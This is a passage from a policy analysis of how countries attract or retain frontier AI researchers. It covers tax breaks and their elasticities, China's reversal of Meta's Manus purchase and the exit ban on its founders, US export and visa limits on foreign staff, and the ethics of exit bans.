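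An elasticity that high can make a tax break nearly free. Suppose a country has 100 foreign researchers on €1 million each and cuts their tax rate from 50 to 30 per cent. Each now keeps €700,000 instead of €500,000, a rise of 40 per cent, so by the Danish estimates their number grows to between 166 and 196. The government collected €50 million a year from them before the cut and collects between €50 million and €59 million after it.

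Pre-tax pay fell for foreigners who used the Danish scheme, so their employers got part of the benefit. That could help European start-ups that are short of cash, but it reduces the tax the government collects. If neighbouring countries copy the scheme, much of the gain disappears. Kleven and colleagues warned that the effect they estimated was large enough to set off severe tax competition.

Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva studied people more like AI researchers in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016). They used American and European patent records since 1977 to track inventors' moves between eight rich countries, and ranked inventors by how often later patents cited their work. Those in the top 1 per cent, whom they call superstars, are likely to pay the top tax rate, while most less successful inventors in the same country do not. The economists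 compared the two groups when top rates changed, which let them separate the effect of tax from other changes in that country.

They found an elasticity of about 1 for foreign superstars and 0.03 for superstars in their home country, so tax clearly affects where foreigners go but has almost no effect on whether natives stay. The table applies those figures to an invented country that lowers its top tax rate from 50 to 45 per cent and has 1,000 native and 50 foreign star researchers, each earning €1 million.

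| | Cut for everyone | Cut for foreigners only |
|---|---|---|
| Extra native researchers | 3 | 0 |
| Extra foreign researchers | 5 | 5 |
| Tax lost on those already there | €52.5 million | €2.5 million |
| Tax gained from the extra people | €3.6 million | €2.25 million |
| Net cost per extra researcher | €6.1 million | €50,000 |

The difference explains why governments limit these schemes to newcomers, even though native researchers may resent paying more tax than newly arrived colleagues.

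The elasticities for inventors may well not apply to frontier researchers. Most of those inventors could do similar work in any of the eight countries, because all of them had industrial laboratories. A researcher who pre-trains frontier models can do so at only a few firms, so a lower tax rate in a country without one of those firms is of little use. Akcigit and colleagues found a milder version of this effect among inventors, who responded less to a country's taxes when their company did more of its research there. Patent records also cover few frontier researchers, because their employers rarely file patents.

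For at least six years, Italy charges income tax on only 10 per cent of the pay of researchers who move there from abroad. Someone on €1 million would keep around €950,000, about twice as much as in California. Yet Italy is not among the countries that Stanford HAI lists as making notable models in 2025, which suggests that tax is not decisive in attracting frontier labs. The exemption saves researchers less on the salaries that Italian employers actually offer, which at AI4I in Turin, for example, are at most €162,000.

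Other tax schemes are capped below the salaries at issue. The Netherlands lets newcomers receive 30 per cent of their pay tax-free, but in 2026 only on the first €262,000. The most anyone can save is about €39,000 a year, which may influence an engineer choosing between Amsterdam and Berlin but is only 4 per cent of a €1 million salary.

Tax could have more effect on where a lab's existing staff live. Akcigit and colleagues found that tax affects location more for inventors in multinational companies, who can move without changing employer. A tax break might well bring a Google DeepMind researcher to the company's Zurich office instead of its Paris one. The host country would gain tax revenue and some local spillovers, but no control over the research.

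For people who already own valuable shares, the tax on gains can matter more than the tax on salaries. Since April 2025 Britain has not taxed most newcomers on foreign income and gains for their first four years. A researcher who holds Anthropic shares, and is neither an American citizen nor a long-term permanent resident, could in principle move to London and sell them without paying capital gains tax in Britain or the United States. Compared with selling in California, this would save about $3.7 million on a gain of $10 million, more than most British employers could offer in salary over a decade.

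### Beijing and the sale of Manus

China has also tried to stop people and companies from leaving. The best-documented case is Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025, after the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let its parent company get round American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

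Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the start-up Manus, for about $2 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), relaying the Financial Times. They could still travel within the country. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

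On 27 April the planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase. Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data generated since the acquisition (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Regulators had told the company that its business would not suffer once the separation was complete, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, another account of the Financial Times' reporting.

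The authorities had lifted the restriction on Xiao by 8 October, about half a year after imposing it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). It is unclear whether Ji is also free to travel. Manus raised more than $500 million that month from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. It had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay, and it plans to hire in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026).

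Beijing's intervention achieved its aim, as Meta lost Manus and Chinese investors paid to keep the company running. The founders may even have ended up better off, although they did not choose the risk. Few countries could repeat this, because it depended on domestic investors with half a billion dollars to spend. Manus does not train frontier models and has relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so Beijing's concern evidently extends well beyond the few people with pre-training expertise.

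The longer-term effects are harder to see and probably less favourable. Moving to Singapore did not protect the founders once they attended a meeting in Beijing. Later founders could decide to stay in China, or to leave before hiring anyone there and never go back. Fortune mentions TikTok and the fashion retailer Shein as other Chinese companies that moved to Singapore without escaping political pressure.

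In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Neither report shows how many people are affected, and advice against travel is much milder than an exit ban. But researchers who can't travel to the United States will also find it hard to interview for jobs there.

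### American limits on foreign staff

The United States does not stop its AI researchers from leaving, but it limits what foreigners may work on. Under its export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, so the employer may need a licence. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model for 19 days, though some of them had presumably helped to build it. About two thirds of the top researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad, according to the Carnegie count, so a similar but lasting rule would force labs to reorganise most of their teams or move work overseas.

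Since 2020 a US presidential proclamation has denied entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to universities that the US government links to China's armed forces. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

The clearest evidence that suspicion drives researchers away comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage. Many of its cases were against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding. Interface cites a finding that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States rose by 75 per cent. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 such scientists and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61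 per cent had thought about leaving, though people who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey. The initiative very probably caused some of the increase in departures, but not all of it, because China's rising science budgets were attracting people in the same years.

Companies can drive people away in the same way. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China made up about 40 per cent of his reasons for leaving. He stayed in the American industry, so the United States did not lose him, but he might have had fewer reasons to stay if every lab had made similar statements.

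Security limits serve a purpose, because a lab's training methods are worth billions of dollars and foreign intelligence services want them. Employees with family in China may also face pressure that most of their colleagues do not. Limiting access to the most sensitive code for staff of every nationality, and checking how they use it, would address much of this risk while excluding fewer people. Rules based on nationality also miss American citizens who sell secrets for money.

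### Retention against recruitment

A rough calculation shows why exit limits may appeal more to China than to other countries. Carnegie's 2025 figures show about 45 Chinese-trained authors abroad for every 100 working in China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that a tenth of the group they studied returned within six years, and at that rate fewer than one of the 45 would return each year. If two of the 100 in China would otherwise leave each year, an exit ban that stopped both would increase China's total even if it deterred everyone abroad from returning.

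India would lose researchers under the same ban on leaving. In the 2022 MacroPolo data, only about a fifth of its top researchers had stayed, so about 400 were abroad for every 100 at home. For each 100 at home, a ban would keep two people a year from leaving and could deter six or seven from returning.

The calculation gives every researcher equal weight. Most of the ten who went back to China founded companies or took senior posts, and people with such good prospects elsewhere are probably the most careful to keep their freedom to leave. An exit ban would also discourage students from going home after a foreign doctorate, and researchers who stay against their will may not do their best work.

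An exit ban would be hard to justify to the people it held, even if it increased the number of researchers in the country. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows exceptions for national security, but only where they are necessary and set out in law. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. A frontier researcher in London with a non-compete clause has agreed to it, is paid while it lasts and can still travel. By contrast, Xiao and Ji had been told only that regulators were reviewing their company's sale.
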